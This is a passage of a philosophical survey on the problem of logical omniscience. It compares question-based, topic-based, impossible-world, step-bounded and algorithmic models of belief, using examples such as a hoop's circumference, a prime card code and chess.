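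Hoek discusses no such pair of questions in either *Questions in Action* or *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*. He could allow worlds where space is curved. The diameter would then no longer determine the circumference, and the woman could believe that the hoop is 10 cm across and that space is flat without believing anything about the ribbon. But suppose she asks herself a single question that combines how wide the hoop is, how far round it is and whether space is flat. Her view on that question must include the two things she already believes, and only worlds with a circumference of 10π cm are compatible with both. She would therefore learn where to cut the ribbon just by asking the question, even if she had never heard of π.

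The egg case doesn't depend on the shape of space. Hoek uses Joe and his thirteen cartons to show that full closure is too strong a requirement, but he doesn't return to the example after setting out his own theory. The theory's implications for Joe depend on how his beliefs are organised. If "How many cartons are there?" and "How many eggs are in each?" are separate questions for him, he needn't have a view on the total. If he has one belief that answers both together, it includes the total, because every complete answer to the joint question settles the number of eggs.

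The second description fits Joe better. He is looking at the box and would tell anyone who asked that it holds thirteen cartons of a dozen. On Hoek's account, Joe only had to bring the two numbers together, which he has done, and multiplying them is not a further step. The same would be true if there were 6,847 crates with 389 eggs in each.

Explicit omniscience also returns. "Is 107 prime?" has the same answer in every possible world, so its partition has a single cell containing all of them. Hoek calls this the trivial question and notes that it is part of every other question. Since people believe the parts of what they believe, anyone who believes anything believes that 107 is prime. Hoek suggests that his theory begins to explain, "faintly", why someone can believe the axioms of arithmetic without believing that there are infinitely many primes, since none of the axioms mentions primes.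 But if the axioms and the theorem are both necessary, they too answer the trivial question, and partitions can't represent that only the theorem mentions primes.

### Chip's code and the list of primes

In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal raise a similar problem about Chip's card code. Hoek's theory gets one version of the case right. Suppose Chip believes that the code is 107 only in answer to the yes-or-no question "Is the code 107?". The "no" cell contains worlds where the code is 108, which isn't prime, and worlds where it is 109, which is. So the question whether the code is prime is not part of Chip's question, and he needn't have a view on it.

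But Chip has read the number off his card, and when a bank teller asks for the code he says "107" without hesitating. He has answered the question "What is the code?", which has a separate cell for every possible code. Each cell settles whether the code is prime, whether it is the 28th prime, and everything else about the number, so by the rule about parts, Chip believes all of it. If he couldn't have this belief without knowing all those things, hardly anyone would have beliefs about dates or telephone numbers.

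Richard Teague had already objected to the rule about parts with the example of a detective who decides that the butler did it but has never considered the chauffeur. Chip's case doesn't depend on inattention, which is how a defender of the rule might explain the detective's case.

Yalcin's version puts no such constraint on the parts of a question. It allows Chip to have no answer to "Is the code prime?", but it also allows someone to know the date without knowing the month. Kipper and colleagues point out that on any theory of this type, a person who believes one answer to a question also believes every answer to that question that it entails. "The code is prime" is a partial answer to "What is the code?", so Chip still believes, in answer to that question, that his code is prime.

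Dropping all the rules about parts would leave another problem. Chip might have a list of the three-digit primes (101, 103, 107 and so on) and believe that his code is on it, without realising that these are the primes. "Is the code on this list?" and "Is the code a three-digit prime?" divide the worlds in the same way. As in the hoop case, the partition view treats them as the same question, so a "yes" to one is a "yes" to the other.

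Kipper and colleagues also argue that Hoek's theory fails on Juliet, the example that motivated it. When she read the note, she believed that Romeo's number ends in 6300. In the phone booth she dials the first six digits, which suggests that she has at least a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?". "Does it end in 6300?" is part of that question, so her view on the whole number should include the last four digits. Hoek could reply that in the booth she has no view on the whole number or on its last four digits, but on his account anyone who poses a question thereby acquires a view on it, if only the trivial one. Juliet is wondering in the booth what the last four digits are, so the theory implies that she should know them.

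Kipper and colleagues consider three replies on Hoek's behalf. On the first, the metalinguistic strategy, Chip believes that his code is prime but not that the sentence "The code is prime" is true. They answer that he might be deciding whether to change his code to a prime for security, and the outcome would depend on the number he has, not on the meaning of an English sentence. A defender of the classical model could also use this strategy from the start, so there would be less need to tie beliefs to questions.

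The second reply adds impossible worlds, such as one where the code is 107 but not prime. It would also add worlds where it is 5 July but not July. The date would then no longer settle the month, and hardly any question would be part of any other.

The remaining reply is to give up the rules that cause the trouble. Hoek can't easily do this, because the rules follow from his account of action. Kipper and colleagues think he might be able to drop the rule that goes from part to whole. Its proof assumes that someone who would choose an option on its own would still choose it together with a bet. But he would then lose his explanation of how Mandy links Detroit to Michigan, and the rule that gives Chip his unwanted beliefs would remain.

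### A small question that is hard to answer

Supporters of the view can say that it was meant to cover only failures due to limits on which questions people can ask. Yalcin takes the limit to be how fine a division a person can represent. Kipper and colleagues explain that he calculates the number of bits a question requires by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of its cells, or possible answers, and rounding up. A yes-or-no question requires 1 bit. If any three digits are allowed, "What is the code?" has 1,000 cells and requires 10 bits.

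This measure captures the room needed to represent an answer but leaves out the time needed to compute it, as the chess example shows. Answering "Is there a forced checkmate?" takes 1 bit and answering "What is the position?" takes about 133, yet the first question is harder. A player may even know a method that would settle it, by working through every move and reply, but it would take far too long.

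Hoek's theory has the same difficulty in another form. Given the rules of chess, a complete description of a position settles whether there is a forced mate, so the question of whether there is a forced mate is part of the question of what the position is. The theory therefore implies that a player who knows the position believes the right answer about the mate without further effort.

Hoek gives three reasons why some deductions are hard. The question may require new concepts, as King William would have needed the concept of nuclear war, it may be hard to think of, like the question about Kate, or it may be big. A visitor to a city may know the way from the hotel to the square, from the square to the museum and from the museum to a restaurant, but be unable to find a short way back from the restaurant. A friend with the same information sees at once that the hotel is a few streets away,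 because she has a view of the whole layout. London taxi drivers spend three to four years acquiring such a view, and in those who succeed, part of the hippocampus, a region of the brain, grows.

The taxi drivers are good evidence that connecting information takes effort and brain tissue. But in Hoek's theory all the effort goes into the larger question, and answering its parts takes no further effort. That is plausible for "What month is it?" but not for checkmate or the Rubik's cube, one of the puzzles with which Hoek introduces the problem of deduction. If the cube turns in the normal way, its scrambled state determines which moves will solve it, so on this theory anyone who has taken in all its faces should know what to do.

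Pérez Carballo's main illustration is open to the same objection. The citizens of Königsberg wondered whether a round trip through the city could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. According to Hoek, Pérez Carballo thinks that Leonhard Euler solved the problem by asking a new question about which network of points and lines represents the bridges and the land between them. This describes Euler's insight well, but the layout of the city determines which network represents it, and the network determines whether such a route exists. By Hoek's rule about parts, any citizen who knew the layout would already have known the answer.

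### When people don't act on their answers

Kipper and colleagues also think Hoek ties belief too tightly to action. On his principle, a belief guides every choice that raises its question. Yet Juliet might be able to tell a friend Romeo's number but not dial it. She might know it on an ordinary day and forget it in a panic or with loud music playing. Chip might pick out his code from a list of options but fail to fill it in on a blank form. In each pair of cases, the answer to the same question determines which action would succeed, so the theory predicts the same behaviour in both.

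Hoek made the link strict so that beliefs would still predict what people do. Kipper and colleagues reply that we predict the behaviour of matches perfectly well although they light only where there is oxygen. Beliefs could likewise guide action under normal conditions, of which the question someone faces would be just one. They call this proposal tentative, and it needs an independent account of which conditions are normal. But it does show that a theory can give up Hoek's strict principle without giving up prediction. (They also bring in the methods by which people work out answers.)

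### Topics instead of partitions

The hoop example defeats the question-based view because that view builds questions from possible worlds. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) avoid this problem by giving the content of a sentence two components: the set of worlds where the sentence is true, and its topic, or what it is about. They don't define topics as partitions of possible worlds. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both true in every world, but they have different contents because one is about numbers and the other is about triangles.

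One content includes another when the first entails the second and the first's topic includes the second's. Anyone who knows the first content also knows the second. For instance, knowing that Jones is horrendously late requires knowing that he is late. But someone can know that 113 guests came to a ball without knowing that the number of guests was prime, even though the first entails the second.

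On this view, "the hoop is 10 cm across" and "the hoop is 10π cm round" can be different beliefs. They seem to have different topics, since one is about a straight distance and the other about the length of a curve. That would explain why someone who has only thought about the hoop's width has no belief about its circumference, but the explanation doesn't apply to the woman with the scissors, who has thought about both.

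Hawke and colleagues hold that negation doesn't change a sentence's topic and that "and" and "or" merge the topics of the sentences they join. Suppose the woman considers the sentence "The hoop is 10 cm across, and either it is 10π cm round or it isn't." In flat space, the first half entails that the hoop is 10π cm round, so the whole sentence does too. The whole sentence's topic also includes both the width and the circumference, so its content includes the content of "the hoop is 10π cm round". If she knows the whole sentence, then, she knows where to cut. Yet she has only added to her measurement a triviality that anyone who understands it would accept.

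The same reasoning applies to pure mathematics. "107 is prime" and "107 is prime or it isn't" are true in the same worlds and have the same topic, so by these definitions they have the same content. Someone who has never thought about 107 may then know neither, but the definitions imply that anyone who knows the trivial one knows the other. Topics don't help with Joe's case either, because "there are thirteen dozen eggs" and "there are 156 eggs" are surely both about how many eggs there are.

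Hawke and colleagues have two further resources. The first is fragmentation: the woman might know the width and the triviality without knowing them together. But as Soysal argued about Ola, a person can have both in mind at once and still be stuck. The second is that inference can destroy knowledge. In their example, Beth knows one theorem because her tutor told her, and believes another because her professor mistakenly told her it was true. When she proves that the two are incompatible, she sensibly suspends judgement about the first and so no longer knows it. This limits closure for knowledge, but it doesn't explain the ribbon case, because the woman hasn't lost any knowledge. Hawke and colleagues also say that they are asking what knowing one thing requires of any agent, leaving aside what she can compute.

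Jago (2024), in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics*, starts from states instead of whole worlds. A state is a piece of a situation, such as the hoop's being red, and it makes a sentence true when all of it is relevant to the sentence's truth. States combine, so the hoop's being red and its being thin together make "the hoop is red and thin" true. A person's total belief state is a set of such states. She believes a sentence when two conditions hold:

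- every state in her belief state has a part that makes the sentence true;
- every state that makes the sentence true is part of some state in her belief state.

The second condition limits her beliefs to subjects her belief state already covers, so believing that the wall is blue doesn't commit her to believing that either it is blue or something is wrong with the lights.

Jago takes states as basic, so his theory can treat the hoop's being 10 cm across and its being 10π cm round as different states. His definitions don't require them to be different, but if they are, the theory can describe the woman even when she has both topics in mind. More than one state makes the sentence with the trivial second half true. In one, the hoop is 10 cm across and 10π cm round, and in another, it is 10 cm across but not 10π cm round. If her belief state contains the second state, not every state in it makes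 "the hoop is 10π cm round" true, so she doesn't believe that sentence.

Her belief state covers both topics, so a difference of topic no longer explains her ignorance. Her ignorance now depends on a state in which a perfectly circular hoop in flat space has the wrong circumference. No possible world contains such a state, but it always exists in Jago's theory because any two states have a combination.

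## Can belief be modelled with impossible worlds or with sentences?

Jago's state with the wrong circumference closely resembles an impossible world, which is a scenario where some logical or mathematical truth fails. In 1975, Hintikka proposed adding impossible worlds to his own model of belief, because an impossible scenario can look possible to someone with limited powers of reasoning. An agent still believes whatever is true in every world that her beliefs don't rule out, but some of those worlds may now be impossible.

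### A model with four worlds

Four worlds are enough to model the beliefs of the woman who has measured her hoop. In all of them, the hoop is a perfect circle and space is flat.

| World | Hoop's diameter | Hoop's circumference | Is 107 prime? | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 10 cm | 10π cm | Yes | Yes |
| w2 | 10 cm | 20 cm | Yes | No |
| w3 | 10 cm | 10π cm | No | No |
| w4 | 11 cm | 11π cm | Yes | Yes |

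Her ruler excludes w4, so her belief state is {w1, w2, w3}. The hoop is 10 cm across in all three worlds, so she believes that it is. She doesn't believe that it is 10π cm round, because that isn't true in w2, or that 107 is prime, because that isn't true in w3, so the model avoids both forms of omniscience.

The model can also separate them. With the belief state {w1, w3} she would know where to cut the ribbon but still have doubts about 107, and with {w1, w2} it would be the other way round. A pupil whose belief state is {w2} believes that the hoop is 20 cm around, but it doesn't follow that she believes everything. Fragmentation could describe her only by attributing to her strange opinions about the hoop's width or the curvature of space.

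The model can also explain where people cut the ribbon. Hoek's proof that closure comes back through action relied on the premise that Q is true in every world where P is true. That premise fails once w2 counts as a world. The right place to cut is 31.4 cm in w1 and 20 cm in w2, so neither cut is better in every world where the hoop is 10 cm across. The theorist must then say what each option leads to in an impossible world, which is easy for ribbons but harder for a bet on 107.

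A more direct repair is to treat sentences as the objects of belief. On this syntactic approach, an agent has a list of sentences and believes exactly those. Halpern and Pucella show in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that impossible worlds can give the same result. If the only world the agent leaves open is an impossible one in which only the sentences on her list are true, she believes exactly those sentences.

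### Worlds where anything goes

The table contains only sensible impossible worlds, and a theory needs a rule for which others to admit. The most liberal rule is to count any set of sentences as a world. In some world the hoop is then red and thin without being red, and in another it is both raining and not raining. An agent could believe any set of sentences and nothing else. Since the model allows every belief state, it gives us no reason to expect someone who thinks that the hoop is red and thin to think that it is red.

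In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper argue that a model of real people has to allow them some logical competence. Suppose you see that it is snowing heavily, and you believe that if it snows heavily you should wear a winter jacket. When we explain why you put one on, we assume you can draw the obvious conclusion. A person passes their test of competence if she can immediately answer "yes" when asked whether some easy consequence of her beliefs is true.

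Some theorists require impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, such as a paraconsistent one, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Agents then believe every consequence of their beliefs in the weaker logic, however remote. Bjerring and Skipper give the example of a computer program that generates proofs in classical logic and is limited only by its computing power. The program falls short of omniscience in classical logic, and it would be wrong to describe it as omniscient in some other logic instead.

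Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, adds that the impossibilities in paraconsistent worlds are too blatant. In every such world that breaks the laws of classical logic, some sentence is both true and false. A mathematician who is unsure whether a conjecture is a theorem takes seriously a scenario in which the conjecture is false, but not one in which a number openly both has and lacks some property.

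### How easy steps add up to omniscience

The natural compromise is to require worlds to respect only easy inferences, so that a remote consequence of what is true in a world could fail there but an obvious one could not. Bjerring and Skipper show that no world can respect all easy inferences while a remote consequence fails there. Suppose, for example, that the basic facts of arithmetic are true in a world w but "5,801 is prime" is not.

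1. A chain of easy steps leads from basic arithmetic to "5,801 is prime". As with 107, one tries the smaller primes in turn, here the 21 primes from 2 to 73, and anyone who finds a division too hard to count as one easy step can break it up into subtractions.
2. Basic arithmetic is true in w.
3. The first step in the chain is easy and w respects easy steps, so the result of the first step is also true in w.
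4. The second step therefore starts from sentences that are true in w, and its result is true in w as well. The same goes for every later step.
5. The last step gives "5,801 is prime", which is therefore true in w. But w was supposed to be a world where it isn't.

Every proof is a chain of steps, and in the standard systems of logic each step is easy. So a world that respects every easy inference respects every inference. This is true wherever one draws the line between easy and hard, as long as single steps of a proof count as easy. Likewise, if a person's beliefs are modelled as a list of sentences, and the list includes every easy consequence of the sentences on it, then it includes everything she could ever prove from them.

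It seems that the theorist must model agents either as omniscient or as having no logical competence. Bjerring (2010), in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, examined several attempts to find worlds that model agents between these extremes and concluded that such worlds are hard, if not impossible, to find.

### Coming to believe something in n steps

Bjerring and Skipper accept this result. They respond by treating competence as an ability to form new beliefs, whereas earlier models treated it as a matter of what the agent already believes. They admit the most liberal worlds and add to the model a set R of inference rules and the number n of times the agent can easily apply a rule. They write ⟨n⟩BP for "the agent believes P after some chain of at most n steps". This is true when, for each world the agent leaves open, P follows within n steps from what is true in that world.

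If Q follows from an agent's beliefs within n steps, then ⟨n⟩BQ is true, whether or not she already believes Q. When someone asks her about Q, the question prompts her to infer it, and she can answer "yes". She passes the test even though her beliefs are not closed under even easy inferences.

Suppose the woman with the hoop has three beliefs: the hoop is a circle, it is 10 cm across, and every circle's circumference is π times its diameter. Let R contain rules for applying a general statement to a case, for putting a number into a formula, and for multiplying by π. She can then reason as follows:

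1. The hoop's circumference is π times its diameter.
2. The hoop's circumference is 10π cm.
3. The hoop's circumference is about 31.4 cm.

She can work out where to cut if n is 3, but if n is 2 she gets only as far as "10π cm" and can't find the place on the ribbon. If she had measured the radius instead, she would need four steps, because she would have to double it first. Bjerring and Skipper prove that steps add up in this way. Someone who has never heard of π lacks the third belief, and no one could derive it from the axioms of geometry in three steps.

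The collapse argument doesn't apply, because being reachable within n steps is not transitive. If n is 3, a conclusion six steps away is out of reach until the agent has drawn some of the conclusions in between. Raising n gives a range of agents, from one who can infer nothing to one who can reach everything the classical agent already believes.

Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave R and n open, so the model yields no predictions about anyone until both are specified. The number of steps needed to show that 107 is prime depends on R. It takes five steps if each of the four divisions counts as one step and the conclusion as another, but only one if R includes looking numbers up in a table of primes. The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty, since the puzzle about Jack, Kate and George has a short solution that most people miss.

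Their test also makes the agent's task easier by supplying the conclusion. When the woman is asked "Is the hoop about 31.4 cm round?", she knows which conclusion to try to derive, but with the scissors in her hand she has to find the number herself. If ten inferences are available at every stage, there are 1,000 chains of three steps. According to the model, one of these gives her the answer, but it doesn't explain how she finds that chain.

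### Where knowledge gives out

Jago thinks people's limits are less definite than a number n. When someone fails to know an easy consequence of what she knows, he calls this an epistemic oversight. The collapse argument shows that everyone who isn't omniscient has such oversights. Yet it seems impossible to point to one without accusing the person of irrationality. For example, if Jago knows that it is warm this afternoon and that the washing will dry if it is warm, surely he knows that the washing will dry.

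Jago compares the problem with vagueness. A party guest who takes 3 sweets from a box isn't greedy and one who takes 1,000 is, but nobody can say what the smallest number that counts as greedy is. Likewise, when a long proof leads from things a person knows to a theorem she doesn't know, her knowledge must end somewhere along the way, but we can't say where. On Jago's account, it is never determinate that someone fails to know an easy consequence of what she determinately knows. We may say that she has oversights, but we can never rationally assert that a particular case is one of them.

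Jago's model ranks impossible worlds by the size of the shortest proof that they are contradictory. The measure is 3 for a world where "A" and "if A then B" are true and "B" is false, and 5 for one where "if A then B" and "not B" are true and "not A" is false. The larger the proof, the more seriously a rational person may take the world. Jago intends this as a standard of rationality, not a measure of what people find obvious. It is vague how large the proof must be before a world counts as a genuine option, just as it is vague what height makes someone tall. It can also be indeterminate which worlds a particular agent leaves open.

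Bjerring and Skipper object with the example of a simple program that stores "p₁", "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only easy consequence of what it stores is p₂. Since the program isn't omniscient, it must miss some easy consequence, so it definitely doesn't believe p₂. Jago could reply that it does, because he treats being ready to say "yes" when asked as a good, though fallible, test of belief. But then p₃ is an easy consequence of its beliefs, and the program can't reach p₃ in one step from what it has stored, so the reply only changes which consequence it misses from p₂ to p₃.

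They also imagine asking a person about each easy consequence of her beliefs. She says "yes" every time, which is good evidence that she believes them all, yet we know there is at least one she doesn't believe. Their own model avoids this puzzle because each question prompts an inference, so her answer shows only what she believes by the time she gives it.

Jago's picture suits people better than programs, because people's limits vary with attention and mood. It works best for long proofs. There is plenty of room for a blurred boundary between 3 sweets and 1,000, but there is little in the hoop example. The pupil who can recite the formula clearly knows it, and when she cuts at 20 cm she clearly doesn't know that the hoop is about 31.4 cm round. Only two intermediate results separate the formula from that circumference.

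### Learning that one thing entails another

The probabilistic version of the sentence approach comes from Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He wanted to explain how evidence that scientists already have can support a new theory. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. A Bayesian who is already certain of the drift can't become more confident in the theory by learning of the drift. Garber's solution is that she can become more confident by learning that the theory entails it.

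To allow for this, Garber adds sentences of the form "A ⊢ B", which means that A entails B. The model treats each of them as having no internal structure, so an agent can give it any credence between 0 and 1. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.3 that the theory is true, 0.5 that it entails the drift, and 0.2 that both are true. When she learns that the theory does entail the drift, her credence in the theory rises to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If her credence in both had been 0.15 instead of 0.2, her credence in the theory would have stayed at 0.3. The axioms of probability allow either starting value.

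Garber's agent uses a limited language, made up of the sentences that matter to her current problem and whatever she can build from them with words like "and", "or" and "not". This is enough for the hoop example, because "the hoop is at most 10 cm across" and "the ribbon reaches" can be two simple sentences with credences of 0.7 and 0.5, and she can learn that one entails the other. If "107 is prime" is also a simple sentence, she can doubt that too.

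However, Garber's agent is still omniscient about "and", "or" and "not". Watson had to go through his sentence about sun and wind piece by piece before he saw that it couldn't be true, but she would give it probability 0 at once. Ellery Eells made this objection in 1985. Skipper and Bjerring repeat it in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* and add a more basic objection. People fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, and restricting an agent's vocabulary doesn't represent that.

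Skipper and Bjerring also find that Hacking's personal possibilities, which Pettigrew builds on, permit too much, because no inference is so easy that an agent has to respect it. Their own theory spreads credences over possible and impossible worlds and adds the n-step operator. It replaces the two classical requirements with statements about what an agent can achieve:

- If B follows from A within n steps, and her credence in A is x, then after some chain of at most n steps her credence in B is at least x.
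- If she can prove T from no premises within n steps, then after some such chain her credence in T is 1.

Models with impossible worlds also need a different formula for conditional credence. The usual formula divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B, but in an impossible world "A and B" may not be true even when A and B are both true. The revised formula therefore replaces the credence in "A and B" with the credence assigned to worlds where A is true and B is true, whether or not "A and B" is true there.

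Under Skipper and Bjerring's rule for reasoning, an agent's credences in two incompatible claims can sum to more than 1. Suppose the woman with the hoop, like Pettigrew's agent, has credence 0.5 that the ribbon reaches and 0.5 that it falls short, and that 0.3 of the latter 0.5 belongs to the case where the hoop is at most 10 cm across. She now infers "the ribbon reaches" wherever the hoop is at most 10 cm across. In their model, inference adds sentences to a world but never removes a world or changes its weight. The case with credence 0.3 therefore stays, and in it the ribbon now both reaches and falls short. Her credence that the ribbon reaches rises to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, while her credence that it falls short remains 0.5. Pettigrew's agent would have excluded the contradictory case, but Skipper and Bjerring's agent needs a further rule for discarding worlds in which she has found a contradiction.

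Berto and Jago also worry that the theory covers what people can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring answer that someone who drew every conclusion she could would clutter her mind with trivialities, as Harman warned, and that a formal theory need not specify which inferences are worth making. It is reasonable to leave that question out of the theory, but the theory then gives no grounds for criticising the pupil who knows the formula and cuts at 20 cm anyway.

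### Four approaches compared

Halpern and Pucella compare impossible worlds and lists of sentences with two other approaches from computer science. The awareness approach uses only possible worlds, but an agent must be aware of a sentence before she can know it. Algorithmic knowledge replaces the worlds with a procedure that answers questions.

| Approach | The agent knows a sentence when | The modeller has to supply |
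|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | It is on her list | The list |
| Awareness | It is true in all her worlds and she is aware of it | The sentences she is aware of |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Her algorithm answers "yes" to it | The algorithm |
| Impossible worlds | It is true in all her worlds, possible or not | The impossible worlds |

The four approaches are equally expressive in the sense that, for any finite list of sentences, each can describe an agent who knows exactly those sentences. But the awareness approach can do this only with an agent who considers no worlds possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all her worlds, so she knows exactly the sentences she is aware of, and these have to be specified as the sentences on the list.

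The equivalence no longer holds if the agent must leave open at least one possible world. This requirement doesn't affect lists or algorithms, which don't use worlds. On the other two approaches, everything the agent believes must be true in that possible world, so her beliefs can't contradict one another. If arithmetic holds in every possible world, she can't believe that 7 × 8 = 54 either. The requirement rules out the pupil with the belief state {w2}, because w2 is impossible.

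Probability makes a larger difference, since an agent has to spread her credence over some worlds. In the awareness model these are all possible, so equivalent sentences always have the same probability. A woman with credence 0.7 that the hoop is at most 10 cm across must have credence 0.7 that the 32 cm ribbon reaches, whatever she is aware of. With impossible worlds, her credences in these two sentences can be 0.7 and 0.5. But then the probability of a single sentence only has to lie between 0 and 1, and her credences in "the ribbon reaches" and "the ribbon doesn't reach" can add up to more than 1 or less than 1.

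Halpern and Pucella therefore recommend choosing an approach by the reason for the agent's ignorance. Awareness suits people who lack a concept, as King William lacked the concept of nuclear war. It can also be useful when the details of a computation don't matter. For example, Alice may care only whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, and have no idea what method Eve uses. If the modeller knows the method, algorithmic knowledge is the obvious choice.

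Impossible worlds work well for modelling someone who doesn't know whether a particular number is prime. She takes both answers seriously, and the model has a world for each. The awareness model would give her a single world, in which the number is prime and she is not aware of it. That describes her state of mind from an outsider's point of view. Similarly, the woman with the scissors is aware of the question, since she is wondering how far round the hoop is, and several answers seem possible to her.

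### The chess player's impossible world

Schwarz doubts that adding impossible worlds explains anything. He asks what impossible situation he had in mind when he made a chess move that allowed a forced mate. He didn't imagine one where the opponent's bishop couldn't reach its square, because he knew it could. It is no more plausible that he imagined one where the bishop's move was no threat, or where he had a third reply.

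Halpern and Pucella offer the best answer. They suggest that people describe a situation in outline rather than specifying worlds one by one, and the description may cover impossible worlds. Someone wondering whether each of two numbers is prime can consider all four combinations without settling how multiplication works in each. She can rule out the clearly impossible combinations with a quick test, which might establish that 3 is prime but not that 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. With more effort, she can apply a stricter test and rule out more.

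Schwarz's situation could likewise be an outline. It includes the position, the rules, his move and his king surviving the next two turns, but nothing about what happens after the bishop moves. Jago's worlds can have such gaps, where both an obvious consequence and its denial are missing. Schwarz's questions about the bishop then have no answer, just as there is no answer to how many hairs a character in a novel has. If he had thought through the bishop's move, he would have filled the gap and found the contradiction.

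This addresses which situation he had in mind, but not his point that his difficulty was one of access. The modeller includes a world with that gap because the player overlooked the mate, so the world can't also explain why he overlooked it. Bjerring and Skipper's number n comes closer to explaining it, since a player who can manage three steps will miss a mate that takes eight to find. But a stronger player may find the mate in fewer steps than a weaker one takes without finding it, because she knows which moves are worth checking.

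## Is believing something being able to work it out in time?

A limit on the number of steps a chess player can take doesn't specify which steps she will try, so several theories treat believing something as having a method that gives the answer in time. A description of her method specifies what she tries, in what order, and how long she needs.

### Procedures that return "Yes", "No" or "?"

In the classical model, as Halpern, Moses and Vardi explain in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), the designer of a system ascribes knowledge to its agents, and nobody assumes that the agents compute it. For many purposes this does no harm. Where computing matters, one can give each agent a knowledge algorithm, a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Halpern and Pucella state the rule for a procedure A and a sentence φ:

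An agent knows φ if and only if A(φ) = "Yes".

A "?" means that she can't settle the matter. Here are the answers that three people's procedures might give about the hoop and about 107:

| | "The hoop is 10 cm across" | "The hoop is about 31.4 cm round" | "107 is prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman with the scissors | Yes | ? | ? |
| The pupil who doubles the width | Yes | No | ? |
| A classmate who uses the formula and can test for primes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

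The woman's procedure is only to read a ruler, so she knows the diameter without knowing the circumference. This is possible even though the two sentences are true in the same worlds, because the procedure works on sentences. The model also treats both forms of omniscience alike, since a theorem and a consequence of a measurement are both sentences that a person may or may not have a method for.

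The pupil's "No" is a mistake. A sound procedure returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent leaves open, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of them. Knowledge requires a sound procedure but belief doesn't, so the pupil can believe that her hoop is 20 cm round without believing everything.

Fast, unsound procedures seem to be common. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. In figures Parikh cites from Kahneman's Nobel lecture, 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave the wrong price for the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, because $1.10 splits easily into $1 and 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The students could surely have checked their answer, but the quick method had already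 given them one.

The model works best when the modeller knows the procedure. In computer security, for example, a classical eavesdropper would know the factors of every number she intercepted, so no code that relies on the difficulty of factoring could keep a message secret from her. Halpern and Pucella use a standard description of a more limited eavesdropper, due to Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. She can split a message into its parts, but she can decrypt only what she has the key for. If she intercepts an encrypted message and later a plain one that contains the key, her procedure takes the key from the second, decrypts the first and returns "Yes" when asked whether she has its contents. Without the key, the procedure can't decrypt the message, so it doesn't return "Yes".

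We seldom know people's procedures this well. If Alice doesn't know whether some number is prime, she usually isn't following any method a modeller could easily describe. Halpern and Pucella note that, under the model, we then have to read "Alice knows that it is prime" as "Alice knows that it is prime, as tested by this particular algorithm".

Another question is whether the agent must already have run the procedure. According to Soysal, Parikh's original 1987 definition required that she had actually said "Yes" to the question. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives two numbers that illustrate the difference this makes. Most people have come across the fact that 91 is composite (7 × 13), but may need a while to recall it. Hardly anyone has come across the fact that 83,190 is composite, but people can agree to it at once. Under the 1987 definition,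 nobody knows this second fact until asked, but under the later one they already know it, much as the driver who swerves already believes that a moose is larger than a golf ball.

### Multiplying and factoring

Aaronson discusses Stalnaker's example of asking people whether 43 × 37 equals 1591. Many can confirm this in their heads, since (40 + 3) × (40 − 3) is 1600 − 9. They would find it much harder to name the prime factors of 1591. They might try 2, 3, 5 and so on, and they wouldn't find a factor until the twelfth prime, 37. But the two answers have the same content, so Stalnaker found it unclear whether these people know the prime factors of 1591.

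Aaronson's explanation is that knowing an answer usually means knowing how to work it out. When we ask whether someone knows Spanish, we want to know whether she has a method for handling any number of sentences in a reasonable time. Similarly, someone who knows that 43 × 37 = 1591 has a method for multiplying, though she may have no good method for factoring. The school method multiplies two 100-digit numbers in roughly 10,000 steps. Factoring the product by trying one divisor after another could take 10^100 attempts. Much faster methods exist, but on ordinary computers all the known ones become unworkable as the numbers grow.

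Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square. Aaronson uses this standard to explain what makes a prime "known". In 2011, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. "The first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" also describes exactly one number, which is certainly prime, but nobody would call it a known prime. The difference may be that we have a provably efficient method for writing out the digits of the first number but not the second.

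Shifting from answers to methods also lets an agent's know-how obey sensible closure rules without making her omniscient. Closing a list of sentences under easy inferences leads to omniscience, but a set of methods can safely be closed under the rule that someone who can efficiently perform two calculations can also efficiently perform one on the result of the other. In 1965, the computer scientist Alan Cobham proposed a set of such rules, starting from simple operations like addition and multiplication. The smallest collection of functions that includes these operations and obeys the rules is exactly the collection that a computer can calculate efficiently. Many functions fall outside it. For example, no efficient method raises one large number to the power of another, because the result can have too many digits to write down.

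Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and raises three objections to his own proposal. One is that an agent who can calculate everything efficiently calculable seems to have no methods left to learn. He replies that she may have the latent ability without knowing a suitable method, or may know a method without realising that it does this particular job. This reply requires an account of how people know methods that also avoids omniscience. Aaronson still counts the proposal as progress, because some kinds of ignorance can now be explained without such an account. For example, perhaps nobody can factor huge numbers quickly because no fast method exists.

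Aaronson also asks which family a question belongs to. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family "Is this large number composite?", which people find hard, and to "Is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find easy. He suggests that a person knows the answer if she has a fast method for some family of questions and recognises that this question belongs to it.

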